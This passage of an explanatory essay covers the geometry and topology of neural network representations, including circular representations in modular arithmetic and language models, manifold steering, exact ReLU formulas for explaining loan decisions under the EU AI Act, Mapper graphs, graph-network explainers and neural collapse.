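A circle makes this kind of addition easy if each number a is placed at the angle 360° × a/n. With n = 12, the number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

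A network stores a point on a circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so it cannot add the angles directly. One method multiplies the coordinates, using the formula

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar one for the sine. In the example, this gives (−0.5) × (−1) − (−0.87) × 0 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. Researchers call this method the *clock*.

Another method, the *pizza*, adds the two points as arrows. The sum of the arrows for 8 and 6 is (−1.5, −0.87), which points in the direction 210°, halfway between the two angles. Later layers have to double this angle to get 420°, which is the same as 60°. The possible sums fill a disc, and a sum's length depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The arrows for 8 and 2 point in opposite directions and cancel, so their sum has no direction.

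Ziqian Zhong and colleagues claimed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small transformers learn the clock method with ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the input, and the pizza method with attention whose weights are fixed and equal. If networks trained on the same simple task can learn unrelated methods, researchers may have to analyse each new network from scratch.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, reject this claim. Their argument starts from the total input to each unit in the first layer after the attention step. In line with earlier work, they assume that this input is approximately

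cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ), where θₐ = 2πfa/n and θ_b = 2πfb/n.

The whole number f determines how many times the numbers 0 to n − 1 wind around the circle, and the phases φ and ψ differ from unit to unit. The argument also assumes that φ and ψ follow the same probability distribution, which is plausible because a + b = b + a, and that they vary over a continuous range.

Under these conditions, the phases determine the shape formed by all the units with the same f. If φ = ψ in every unit, the representations of all pairs (a, b) lie on the pizza disc, with coordinates

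(cos θₐ + cos θ_b, sin θₐ + sin θ_b).

If the two phases vary independently, the representations lie on the surface of a doughnut, or torus, with the four coordinates

(cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b, sin θ_b).

The clock can't occur in either case, because its output depends only on the sum a + b.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined hundreds of networks trained on addition modulo 59. The two phases of a unit were nearly equal in both kinds of transformer and in a simpler network that adds the representations of a and b before the first layer. The example clusters they plotted were almost flat discs, with two directions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variance. One of these clusters came from a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock.

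This is good evidence that the clock and pizza networks have the same shape. However, a fourth architecture, which places the representations of a and b side by side instead of adding them, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues emphasise that the disc is a projection of the torus and that both lead to roughly a circle at the output. But the projection destroys the torus's holes, so networks can learn the same sums with topologically different representations in the first layer. Which shape forms seems to depend on how the architecture combines its two inputs.

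### Days and months in language models

Language models also arrange some concepts in circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave a Mistral model and a Llama model 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 such as "Four months from January is". At many layers, the representations of the starting day or month formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto the two directions in which they varied most.

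Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circle, replacing the original representation with a different day's position on it. The answers changed to match the new day. For comparison, they copied in the complete representation of another day. The experiment shows that the later layers can read the starting day from its position on the circle, but not that the model finds the answer by moving around the circle, as a clock network would. The older model GPT-2 also forms such circles but fails at the tasks, so having the circle is not enough to solve them.

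Circles for days and months probably reflect patterns in the training text. Whatever their origin, the model might use them to add by rotating. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using months, weekdays and hours of the day. For periods of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 per cent of the questions about months, 92 per cent of those about weekdays and 97 per cent of those about hours.

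The main method was to copy part of a representation from one prompt into another. For example, while the model processes "two months after April", the experimenters replace the part that encodes April with the matching part from "six months after October". If they have found the right part, the answer should change from June to December, which is two months after October. An optimisation procedure searched for a small set of directions that produced this effect. For prompts about months, it used at most eight directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

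The copying experiments showed where the model does the addition. Each layer consists of an attention step followed by a block of ordinary units. At the last token of the prompt, just before the block in layer 18, copying the starting month or the number of months had the predicted effect in over 95 per cent of cases. Just after the block, the success rate for copying the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and copying the answer began to work. This block therefore combines the two inputs. But Feucht and colleagues could not reliably detect a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

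### Six plus August is fourteen

Between layer 18 and the later circle, the model holds an ordinary number. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the month that corresponds to 14. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but copying them into addition problems produced different numbers. If the model added by going round a circle of twelve months, this difference would have been lost.

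Copying from months to addition produced the predicted number in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and never produced a month. The intermediate number also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. When the model answered a question about months wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", copying still produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

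The number lies on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle of period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position, so 4, 14 and 24 are at 144°. On the circle of period 5, 14 is at 288°, together with 9 and 19. The positions on all the circles together identify one number. Short periods make the result more precise by separating a number from its neighbours. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two units for period 2, which distinguish odd from even sums, the model gave more probability to neighbouring wrong answers.

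Feucht and colleagues found these circles by analysing plain addition, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Setting the angles to those for 6 should change the answer to June, and across the three tasks the answers did shift towards their targets. This is strong evidence that the positions on the circles matter. But the circles had to be enlarged tenfold to get this effect, which suggests that other parts of the representation also carry the sum.

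They also traced the addition to 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the units in that block. Switching off these 28 reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent. When they instead kept the 28 and switched off all the others, accuracy fell only to 86 per cent, so the damage in the first experiment came from losing these particular units. The study covers one model and only questions that require addition, and it does not explain how the model turns 14 into February.

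### Topology, distances or mechanism?

Topology contributes little to this explanation. A circle of twelve months and a circle of ten digits have the same Betti numbers, so we can't predict from the presence of a circle alone whether the model will compute 14 or 2. The circles differ in which numbers are at which angles, which depends on geometry and on how the points are labelled.

The geometry is not a complete explanation either. The circle of months is present at the word "August" in all the layers that Feucht and colleagues examined, but the addition takes place elsewhere, on circles with other periods. To learn which circle the model uses, they had to find the units that combine the inputs and test the model without them. The resulting explanation is a mechanism that includes the circles. Similarly, in the networks trained on addition modulo 59, the disc is useful only because later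 layers in effect double the angle.

Topology may matter more for movement between concepts. A closed loop of the days of the week has two routes from Saturday to Monday, one through Sunday and one through the other four days. Ages form an open curve, with only one route between any two ages. Researchers have studied such routes by *steering*, which means changing a model's output by changing its representations while it runs.

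### Steering along a curve

Researchers usually steer a model from one concept to another by moving its representation in a straight line from the first concept's average to the second's. If the concepts lie on a circle, this line cuts across the inside. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around the circle, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart. Halfway along the line between them, the representation is only 0.22 radii from the centre, where no day lies.

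In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering Llama 3.1 8B along straight and curved paths. They used questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each possible answer, they averaged the representations in layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They steered the model through 50 points along each path and recorded the probabilities of its possible answers.

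On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes an unrelated token became more probable than any day. To measure this difference, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's unsteered answer probabilities. The table shows how far the steered probabilities departed from that curve, and lower numbers mean more natural behaviour.

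| Concept | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The comparison is not entirely fair. The curved path passes through the average representations of Tuesday and Wednesday by design, so it's unsurprising that the model answers Tuesday and Wednesday along the way. Testing a path of straight segments through the same averages would show whether the smooth curve adds anything. Curved steering also changes only the 64 directions in which the representations vary most, while straight steering replaces the whole representation, which may explain some of the odd behaviour on straight paths.

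A reverse experiment partly answers these objections. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of answer probabilities and used optimisation to search for representations that would produce it. The resulting paths resembled the fitted curve. For weekdays, months and letters, the curve accounted for 75 to 78 per cent of the variation, compared with 23 to 42 per cent for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 47 per cent compared with 24 per cent for a straight line.

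Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the representations shapes behaviour. For the tasks they studied, this is reasonable if it refers to how the model expresses its answer. Layer 28 comes well after layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues located the addition in the same model. By layer 28 the sum has become a weekday or month, and steering moves that finished answer around the circle. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they manipulated outputs directly, and they leave intermediate steps of a computation for future work.

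Other studies from 2026 also favour curved paths. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model predicted numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. The experimenters tried to steer the mean of its predictions from 300 towards 700 without changing their spread. Steering in a straight line made the predictions far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along the curve through the model's average activations for intermediate means kept the standard deviation close to 100.

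In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how curved the representations of different concepts are by dividing the distance along the surface by the straight-line distance. Their nonlinear steering method outperformed a linear one most clearly where this ratio indicated strong distortion. This pattern is more informative than an overall advantage because we would expect it if curvature is why linear steering fails.

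These methods usually require researchers to specify the shape in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the weekdays and specified that they form a closed loop. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the geometry from the representations. On four arithmetic tasks, this method reliably moved the model to the target answer, but its paths were more natural than those of other methods only when there were few possible answers.

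### Counting characters in a line

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic went further in identifying which parts of a model use a curved representation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to track how many characters each token adds. The researchers found that it represents the running total as a position on a curve in a low-dimensional space.

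Attention heads then twist this curve so that the model can compare the running total with the width of the line and estimate the remaining space. Later steps arrange these estimates so that a flat boundary separates the cases where the next word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues supported this account by intervening on the representations. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, much as optical illusions distort what people see.

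An unbroken curve with two ends has the same Betti numbers as a single point, so topology can't explain how the model counts. The count depends on how far along the curve the representation lies, and the line break also depends on the heads that compare this position with the line width.

### One function, many shapes

All of these interventions concern particular networks, but researchers often want to infer more generally what a network computes from the shape of its representations. Lukas Braun and colleagues showed in 2025 that this inference can fail for two-layer linear networks, because two such networks can have the same representational geometry and still compute different functions. They can also compute the same function with different geometries.

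The first failure follows from the kind of rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to argue against measures of sharpness. If one layer stretches its representation in some direction and the next layer shrinks it again, a circle in that representation can become a long ellipse without changing the output.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to networks with one hidden layer and a nonlinear activation function. It considered a broad class of parameter changes that leave the network's function unchanged. All of these changes affect the representation through three operations and their inverses: rescaling a unit, duplicating a unit, and adding units whose contributions to the output are zero or cancel out.

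Adding a unit can even change the topology of the representation. Suppose the data lie on a circle, with coordinates x₁ = cos t and x₂ = sin t, and a network has a single hidden unit, ReLU(x₁ + 1), whose value is the network's output. The representation is the interval from 0 to 2, which has no hole. Adding a second unit, ReLU(x₂ + 1), with an outgoing weight of zero turns the representation into a full circle, so β1 goes from 0 to 1, but the output stays the same for every input.

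Theiss and colleagues demonstrated the geometric effect on a small task in which a network detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on. For each network, they made a table of how similar its representations of different inputs were. Networks with surplus units could have almost uncorrelated tables even when they computed exactly the same function, and networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated tables. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience often use such tables to judge whether two systems process information in the same way, but these examples show that the tables can be misleading.

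Even so, the shapes of trained networks needn't be arbitrary. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeatedly found nearly the same disc in networks with the same architecture. Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the function determines the geometry of the networks that compute it with the smallest possible weights. In those networks, each feature's weight in the representation reflects its contribution to the output. Engineers often penalise large weights during training, which pushes networks towards the smallest possible weights but doesn't necessarily get them there.

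In the circle example, setting the second unit's incoming weights to zero reduces the total size of the weights without changing the output, and the circle collapses into a segment. Switching off the second unit also removes the hole and leaves every output the same, and this test needs no assumption about the size of the weights. The hole therefore fails Kostić's condition T3 and explains nothing about what this network does.

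## Explaining a single decision to a person

When a bank rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know why, and what would have changed the decision. The loan officer who signs the letter needs to know the same things, because he has to defend the decision or correct it. A theory of why neural networks generalise is of little use to the applicant.

Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on how people explain things to one another suggests that her questions are typical. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect to hear only the one or two causes that explain the difference. A complete account of a network's calculation would therefore be a poor explanation for the applicant even if she could follow it. Rabiza cites Miller to support his complaint that work on explainable AI has often ignored such findings.

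### What the law asks for

*Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act (current wording on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk) gives people a right to have some decisions explained. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

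The article covers the procedure around a network, such as whether a loan officer could have overruled the score, but does not mention the network's internal workings. Geometry and topology cannot show whether the officer had that power.

The right in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the annex includes systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Credit scoring is on the list. A network that reads hospital scans usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, rather than because Annex III lists it, so a patient probably can't use the right to ask about the label on her scan.

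The right's start date is less clear. Article 86 falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed neither the article nor that date. But it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and most of the duties that follow, until 2 December 2027. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendments don't change the dates of other obligations, which suggests that the right already exists. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, so it is hard to use before the classification rules apply. The amended Act also exempts systems on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps its old software may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article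 86. Public authorities must make such systems comply with the Act by August 2030.

Data protection law already provides a similar right, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, BEUC (2026), the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, describes a case in which a woman wanted a phone contract but an algorithm had rated her financially unreliable. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it had actually used to reach the result. The court added that a complex mathematical formula would not be enough, but that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result might be.

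BEUC argues that an explanation has to help people detect errors, recognise discrimination and decide whether to complain. These purposes require different information. To correct an error, the applicant has to see the data the bank used, whereas to recognise discrimination she has to know which factors affected the decision.

### The exact formula behind one decision

For a ReLU network, geometry supplies an exact formula for any single output. Let D₁ be the table that keeps the first-layer units that are active at a given input and sets the others to zero, and D₂ the same for the second layer. Around that input, a network with two hidden layers computes

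f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying this out gives one weight for each input number, plus a constant. The result is exact throughout the linear region that contains the input.

Suppose that a bank scores applicants with a very small network, where x₁ is monthly spending and x₂ is monthly income, both in thousands of euros:

f = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 3 ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The bank approves a loan if the score is at least 2. Two applicants each spend €1,000 a month, but one earns €990 and the other €1,010. The first ReLU unit is active for both, while the second is active only for the applicant who spends more than she earns.

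| Income | Spending | Exact formula | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €990 | €1,000 | −x₁ + 5x₂ − 2 | 1.95 | Refused |
| €1,010 | €1,000 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | 2.02 | Approved |

The scores are close because the network's output changes continuously, and the two formulas agree wherever spending equals income. The weights, however, change abruptly at that boundary, so an extra euro of spending counts against the first applicant but in favour of the second. If the bank sent each applicant her formula and they compared letters, they would reasonably suspect a mistake, although both formulas are correct.

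The formula can also mislead the refused applicant about what would have changed the decision. She is 0.05 points short. The weight on income is 5, so she would be right to conclude that earning €10 more a month would have been enough. The weight on spending is −1, but she would be wrong to conclude that spending €50 less would also have been enough, because the formula holds only while she spends more than she earns. As she cuts her spending, the score rises to 1.96 at €990 and then falls, reaching 1.88 at €950, so no level of spending would have got her the loan on her income.

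The bank could prevent this misunderstanding by stating where the formula holds. In the example, two conditions define that region, x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂. For a network with thousands of units, there could be thousands of conditions. The formula also has one weight per input, so for a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels it has 10,000 weights, and the formula for a neighbouring region of input space has a different 10,000.

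### What is an exact but unstable explanation worth?

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose that a method should be trusted only if its related explanations are consistent. Much of their concern is with methods that only approximate a network, where an inconsistency may be a sign of error. But the two applicants' formulas are inconsistent because the network itself treats spending differently on the two sides of the line. A method that gave both applicants the same weights would be more consistent but less accurate.

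Schuster and Boge also describe a trade-off between how faithful an explanation is and how easily people can grasp it. A complete description of the network would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could understand it. They add that the right balance depends on the purpose. Someone correcting a faulty model needs more detail than someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction.

The exact formula is therefore more useful to an engineer, who can use it to check a calculation or find inputs where a tiny change reverses the sign of a weight, than to an applicant. It can mislead an auditor looking for discrimination. A weight of zero on an applicant's sex does not prove that sex made no difference, because changing that entry from 0 to 1 may take the input into another region. To find out, the auditor has to change the entry and run the network again.

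### Summarising many regions

Describing many regions at once can make an explanation more stable. LIME, a widely used method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs a model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple formula to the outputs. If the copies are spread evenly over a small circle around x₁ = x₂ = 1, the best-fitting weights are 0.5 for spending and 3.5 for income, halfway between the exact ones. If the circle were much wider than the gap between the two applicants, both would get nearly the same explanation. But that explanation would suggest to the refused applicant that spending more would help, when spending €1,100 would actually lower her score to 1.85.

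*Unwrapping the Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) starts from the exact formulas instead and merges them into a simpler network. One of its examples is credit risk in home lending. Merging nearly identical formulas does little harm, but here merging would erase the change of sign, which the refused applicant needs to know about.

A better summary for both applicants is that spending counts in their favour until it exceeds their income, and against them after that. This covers both regions and explains why the two letters differ. The summary can be this simple because the second ReLU unit compares spending with income, and people have names for both. In an image network, the boundary between two regions may depend on a combination of thousands of pixels that has no name.

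The bank could also skip the weights and look for the smallest change that would have led to approval. For the refused applicant, this is €10 more income. Anyone who can run the network can find such a change by trial and error, but geometry makes it possible to prove that no smaller change would have worked. Standard software can solve the search exactly on each linear region, so it can prove this by checking every region close enough to contain a smaller change. This quickly becomes impractical as networks grow.

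### A map of the model's predictions

Topological tools start from many inputs at once. One of the most common is *Mapper*, an algorithm that Gurjeet Singh and colleagues introduced in 2007 to turn a cloud of points into a simple graph. It has four steps:

1. Give every point a number, using a function called the filter.
2. Divide the range of these numbers into overlapping intervals.
3. Within each interval, group points that lie close together, and draw one vertex for each group.
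4. Connect two vertices if their groups share a point.

For example, the data could be the twelve hour marks on a clock face of radius 1, with height above the centre as the filter and intervals from −1 to −0.4, from −0.6 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 1. The top interval contains the marks from 10 to 2, which form one group, and the bottom contains the marks from 4 to 8, which form another. The middle interval contains two separate groups, 2 to 4 on the right and 8 to 10 on the left. Each side group shares one mark with the top group and one with the bottom, so the graph is a loop of four vertices, which preserves the hole in the middle of the circle.

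The result depends on the settings. If the rule for grouping points in step 3 is loose enough to join marks on opposite sides of the clock, the middle interval yields only one group. The graph is then a line of three vertices with no loop.

Adam Spannaus and colleagues (2024) applied Mapper to the predictions of convolutional networks. According to Rabiza, one task was to predict characteristics of cancers, and another was to sort messages from 20 online discussion groups by topic. Messages from a group on atheism and one on religion, which share much of their vocabulary, formed scattered and overlapping clusters. The networks also misclassified these messages more often. Spannaus and colleagues suggested that networks are likely to misclassify messages in such disconnected areas.

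Rabiza concludes that the graph makes the errors easier to understand but does not explain them in Kostić's sense, because nobody changed the clusters to see whether the predictions would change. This is convincing, but his further argument, that Mapper only summarises the model's behaviour and doesn't influence it, is weaker. A thermometer doesn't influence the weather either, but the temperature it measures can still explain why a pond froze. Rabiza himself says elsewhere in the paper that the explanation lies in the underlying property rather than the picture of it. To test whether the overlap between the two groups of messages causes the errors, an experimenter could replace the shared words and run the network again.

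At most, the person who wrote a message could learn from the graph that the network often gets similar messages wrong. That might be a good reason to have a human check the label, but it doesn't explain why the network assigned that label, since messages in the same cluster can receive different labels.

### Loops in a face

Hamza Elhamdadi and colleagues (2022) used persistent homology to study how software recognises emotions. They applied it to *facial landmarks*, points that mark the position of features such as the eyes and mouth. They computed the barcode of the landmarks at successive moments and measured how much the barcodes differed. For faces the software had correctly classified as surprised, they drew the loops corresponding to the long intervals, which highlighted the eyes and mouth. They proposed that such loops could help identify which parts of a face lead an algorithm to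 recognise an emotion or mistake it for another.

Rabiza objects that this evidence is only a correlation, since Elhamdadi and colleagues neither altered the loops nor proved that altering them would change the classification. He still considers it plausible that the classification depends on the loops, because any change in a face's geometry must, he argues, change its barcode, and because the same patterns recurred across different people.

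The first reason is mistaken, because different faces can have the same barcode. A face with only the left eyebrow raised and its mirror image have the same distances between landmarks, so their barcodes are identical. More importantly, this reason doesn't connect the barcode to the software's answer. The second reason is only another correlation, like the one between barometer readings and storms.

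When a mouth opens, the ring of landmarks around the lips widens and its loop lasts longer, so the height of the mouth might predict the classifier's answer just as well as the loop's lifetime. "The mouth was wide open" would also be a much clearer reason to give someone. To test whether height alone explains the answer, an experimenter could move the lip landmarks so that the height stays the same but the loop's lifetime changes, then run the classifier again.

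### Which connections made the difference?

Rabiza finds the experiments on *graph neural networks* most convincing. These networks take a graph as input rather than a picture or a text, and repeatedly combine each node's information with that of its neighbours. In an example from Rex Ying and colleagues (2019), the nodes are people, the edges are social ties, and the network predicts which sport a person will take up.

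Their program, GNNExplainer, identifies the edges and the attributes of nodes that contribute most to one prediction and presents them as a small subgraph. If the network predicts basketball, the subgraph might contain a circle of friends who like ball games. Ying and colleagues call an edge a good explanation if removing it would make the prediction much less likely. But the original program estimates each edge's influence from gradients and, as Rabiza points out, doesn't remove any edges to check.

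The program CF-GNNExplainer, which Ana Lucic and colleagues published in 2022, searches for the fewest edges whose deletion changes the prediction, then reruns the network to confirm the change. COMBINEX (2025) and XPlore (2026) can also change node attributes. Rabiza accepts these tests as direct evidence that the prediction depends on the graph.

He is right that the prediction depends on how the graph is connected, but it is less clear that topology explains the prediction. Suppose a simple network predicts basketball for anyone with more than half of their friends in a basketball team. A person with five friends, three of them in the team, gets this prediction. Deleting the tie to any one of the three leaves two team members among four friends, exactly half, and the prediction changes. If all five friends played chess instead, the ties would be the same but the network would not predict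 basketball. So the prediction depends on what the friends play as well as on how the graph is connected.

The example also contains three equally small changes, one for each friend in the team. A program that reports only one of them makes that friend seem decisive. "Three of your five friends play" is a better explanation, although it doesn't take the form of a deleted edge. None of these tests can show that friends influence which sport people take up, because they test only how the network uses the graph.

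Still, this method comes closest to answering the applicant's questions, because it shows that changing something specific about the case changes the result. The same procedure works without a graph. For example, the bank can enter an income of €1,000 instead of €990 and see whether the decision changes.

Rabiza is less impressed by GSNAc, a classifier by Üçer and colleagues (2022) that turns a table of data into a graph and labels each new item by its similarity to known ones. They used it to classify nerve cells of a small worm. Rabiza calls the dependence on similarity trivial because the programmers wrote it into the classifier, and he would accept an explanation only if, for instance, other reasonable methods gave the same label. This standard suits a biologist who wants to know whether the cell belongs to the class, but someone who only wants to know why the program chose the label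 can hardly get a better answer than the rule it followed. If a bank refuses everyone who earns less than €1,000, that rule fully explains the refusal, even if other banks have different rules.

### Do these explanations help people?

Rabiza expects topological explanations to be easier to follow than mechanistic ones, partly because a person only has to learn the relevant mathematical concepts. Most loan applicants would struggle with those concepts, and even a loan officer may never have seen a barcode or a Mapper graph. Rabiza cites no study of people using any of these tools.

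A study of topological explanations should measure more than whether users feel that they understand, because Schuster and Boge warn that explanations of AI systems can create an illusion of understanding. A better experiment would give three groups of loan officers the same applications and the network's scores. The first group would get no explanation, the second a topological explanation, and the third a simple statement of the smallest change that would reverse the decision. All three groups would then predict how the score changes when an applicant's income or spending changes, and pick out the cases in which the network is wrong. The topological tool is worth learning only if it helps the officers more than the simple statement does.

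Defenders of these tools can reasonably reply that they are meant for developers and auditors, who are trained to read them and are interested in patterns across many cases. A Mapper graph can show a developer a group of messages that the network often confuses, and the developer can then collect more examples or merge two categories that overlap too much. The average lifetimes that Datta and colleagues measured could alert an auditor to unfamiliar inputs.

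Among Rabiza's examples, the closest to a fault comes from Purvine and colleagues (2023). They made Mapper graphs of the representations in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and found that early layers can separate classes by their background pixels. A network that relied on the background might recognise ships by the blue around them and fail on a ship in dry dock. Testing on ordinary photographs could miss the problem, because most photographs of ships show them at sea.

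The graphs do not prove that the network makes this mistake. The classes formed clear, separate branches in the last convolutional layers, and the later layers may use the background very little. But a developer can now test for the mistake by pasting the ships onto grass and the deer onto water, running the network again and counting how many labels change.

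## Why the shapes arise: data statistics, symmetry and training

A circle of months may help explain how a language model answers questions, but it doesn't explain why the model has the circle. Patterns in the training text might produce the circle, which the model then uses to compute its answers. In that case, the text adds an earlier step to the geometric explanation. But the text might instead produce the circle and the answers separately, just as a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and a storm. The text would then replace the circle as the explanation. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the shape inside a trained network, as the steering experiments did, as well as the data or training that produced it.

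### Classes that shrink to points

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when engineers keep training an image classifier after it labels every training image correctly. They trained 480 networks and kept the one with the best learning rate for each of 21 combinations of architecture and image collection. They gave neural collapse its name and found that it has four parts in the last layer before the output:

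- The representations of each class's training images shrink towards their average.
- The class averages end up equally far from their common centre, in directions as far apart as possible.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network gives an image the label of the nearest class average.

Three class averages form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The general shape is called a *simplex*. To find the angles between the averages, take C arrows of length 1 with the same cosine c between every pair. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(C − 1). Neural collapse approaches this limit, an angle of 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.

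After the collapse, the network's last step is easy to describe, but this doesn't explain how the earlier layers brought the representation of a frog photograph close to the average for all frog photographs.

### Deriving the collapse without any images

Several groups have derived neural collapse from the *unconstrained features model*, which replaces all the layers before the last with a table of free numbers. Training can then place each image's representation wherever it likes. As *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) sets out the model, training minimises

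Σₙ ℓ(Whₙ, yₙ) + (λ/2)‖W‖² + (λ/2)‖H‖².

Here hₙ is the representation of image n, yₙ is its label, W contains the last layer's weights and H contains all the representations. The loss ℓ penalises wrong or low-confidence answers, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large values.

Each class shrinks to a point because all images with the same label have the same best representation. With W held fixed, the part of the formula that involves one image is ℓ(Wh, y) + (λ/2)‖h‖². For the usual loss functions, this has a single minimum, whose position depends on the image only through its label. The simplex arises, at least when the classes are equally large, because the penalty limits the length of the vectors, and for a given length the loss is lowest when the classes are as far apart as possible.

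The formula doesn't depend on any property of the images, which helps explain why collapse occurs in so many image collections. For the same reason, the model can't explain generalisation. It would still predict collapse if someone shuffled the labels at random, even though a network that memorised shuffled labels could only guess on new images.

Later work has tried to restore the layers that the simplified model leaves out. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) notes that real networks train differently from that model. For the networks it studies, it gives conditions under which the features of each class shrink to a point, and shows that training meets them. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) analyzes the path of training, but only for shallow networks and for classes that already point in clearly different directions. *Neural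 Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) covers much deeper architectures, but its result concerns the best possible solutions, which training may not reach.

The training algorithm may matter too. The simplified model includes the penalty on large numbers in the loss, whereas AdamW, a widely used algorithm, shrinks the weights in a separate step. *Optimizer choice matters* examines how this difference affects collapse, a question that earlier work had neglected.

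### Training images and new images

Papyan and colleagues observed that accuracy on new images and resistance to adversarial examples improved as the networks collapsed, and credited the collapse with these benefits. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, objected that nearly all the evidence concerned training images. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them approached zero for training images but not for new ones. When they increased the number of training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the new images clustered more tightly and the training images less tightly.

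A complete collapse on new images is hardly possible. If every new image landed on the point of its class even after training on ten examples, ten examples would be enough to learn the best possible classifier. A complete collapse could also be harmful. Suppose a network learns to sort five kinds of animal photograph and five kinds of object photograph into just two classes, animals and objects, and every photograph lands on one of two points. Nobody can then tell from its point which of the ten kinds a photograph is with more than 20 per cent accuracy.

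Hui and colleagues tested a milder version of this example. They trained a network to separate animals from objects, saved copies at several points during training, and retrained each copy to recognise eight specific classes. Copies that had collapsed further did worse. But those copies had presumably also trained for longer, so another effect of long training could be responsible.

Networks that see each training example at most once don't collapse onto their training data, but they can perform as well on new data as networks trained for many passes. This is stronger evidence against collapse as an explanation of generalisation. Hui and colleagues conclude that neural collapse is mainly a fact about optimisation. The simplified model supports this view because it produces the simplex from labels and a penalty alone.

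### A circle from a table of word counts

Nobody labels the months for a language model, so its circle needs a different origin. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words occur near each other. They begin with word embedding models such as word2vec, simple forerunners of today's language models that learn one list of numbers per word from these counts alone. Earlier work had shown that such models in effect learn the main patterns of a table with the entries

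Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

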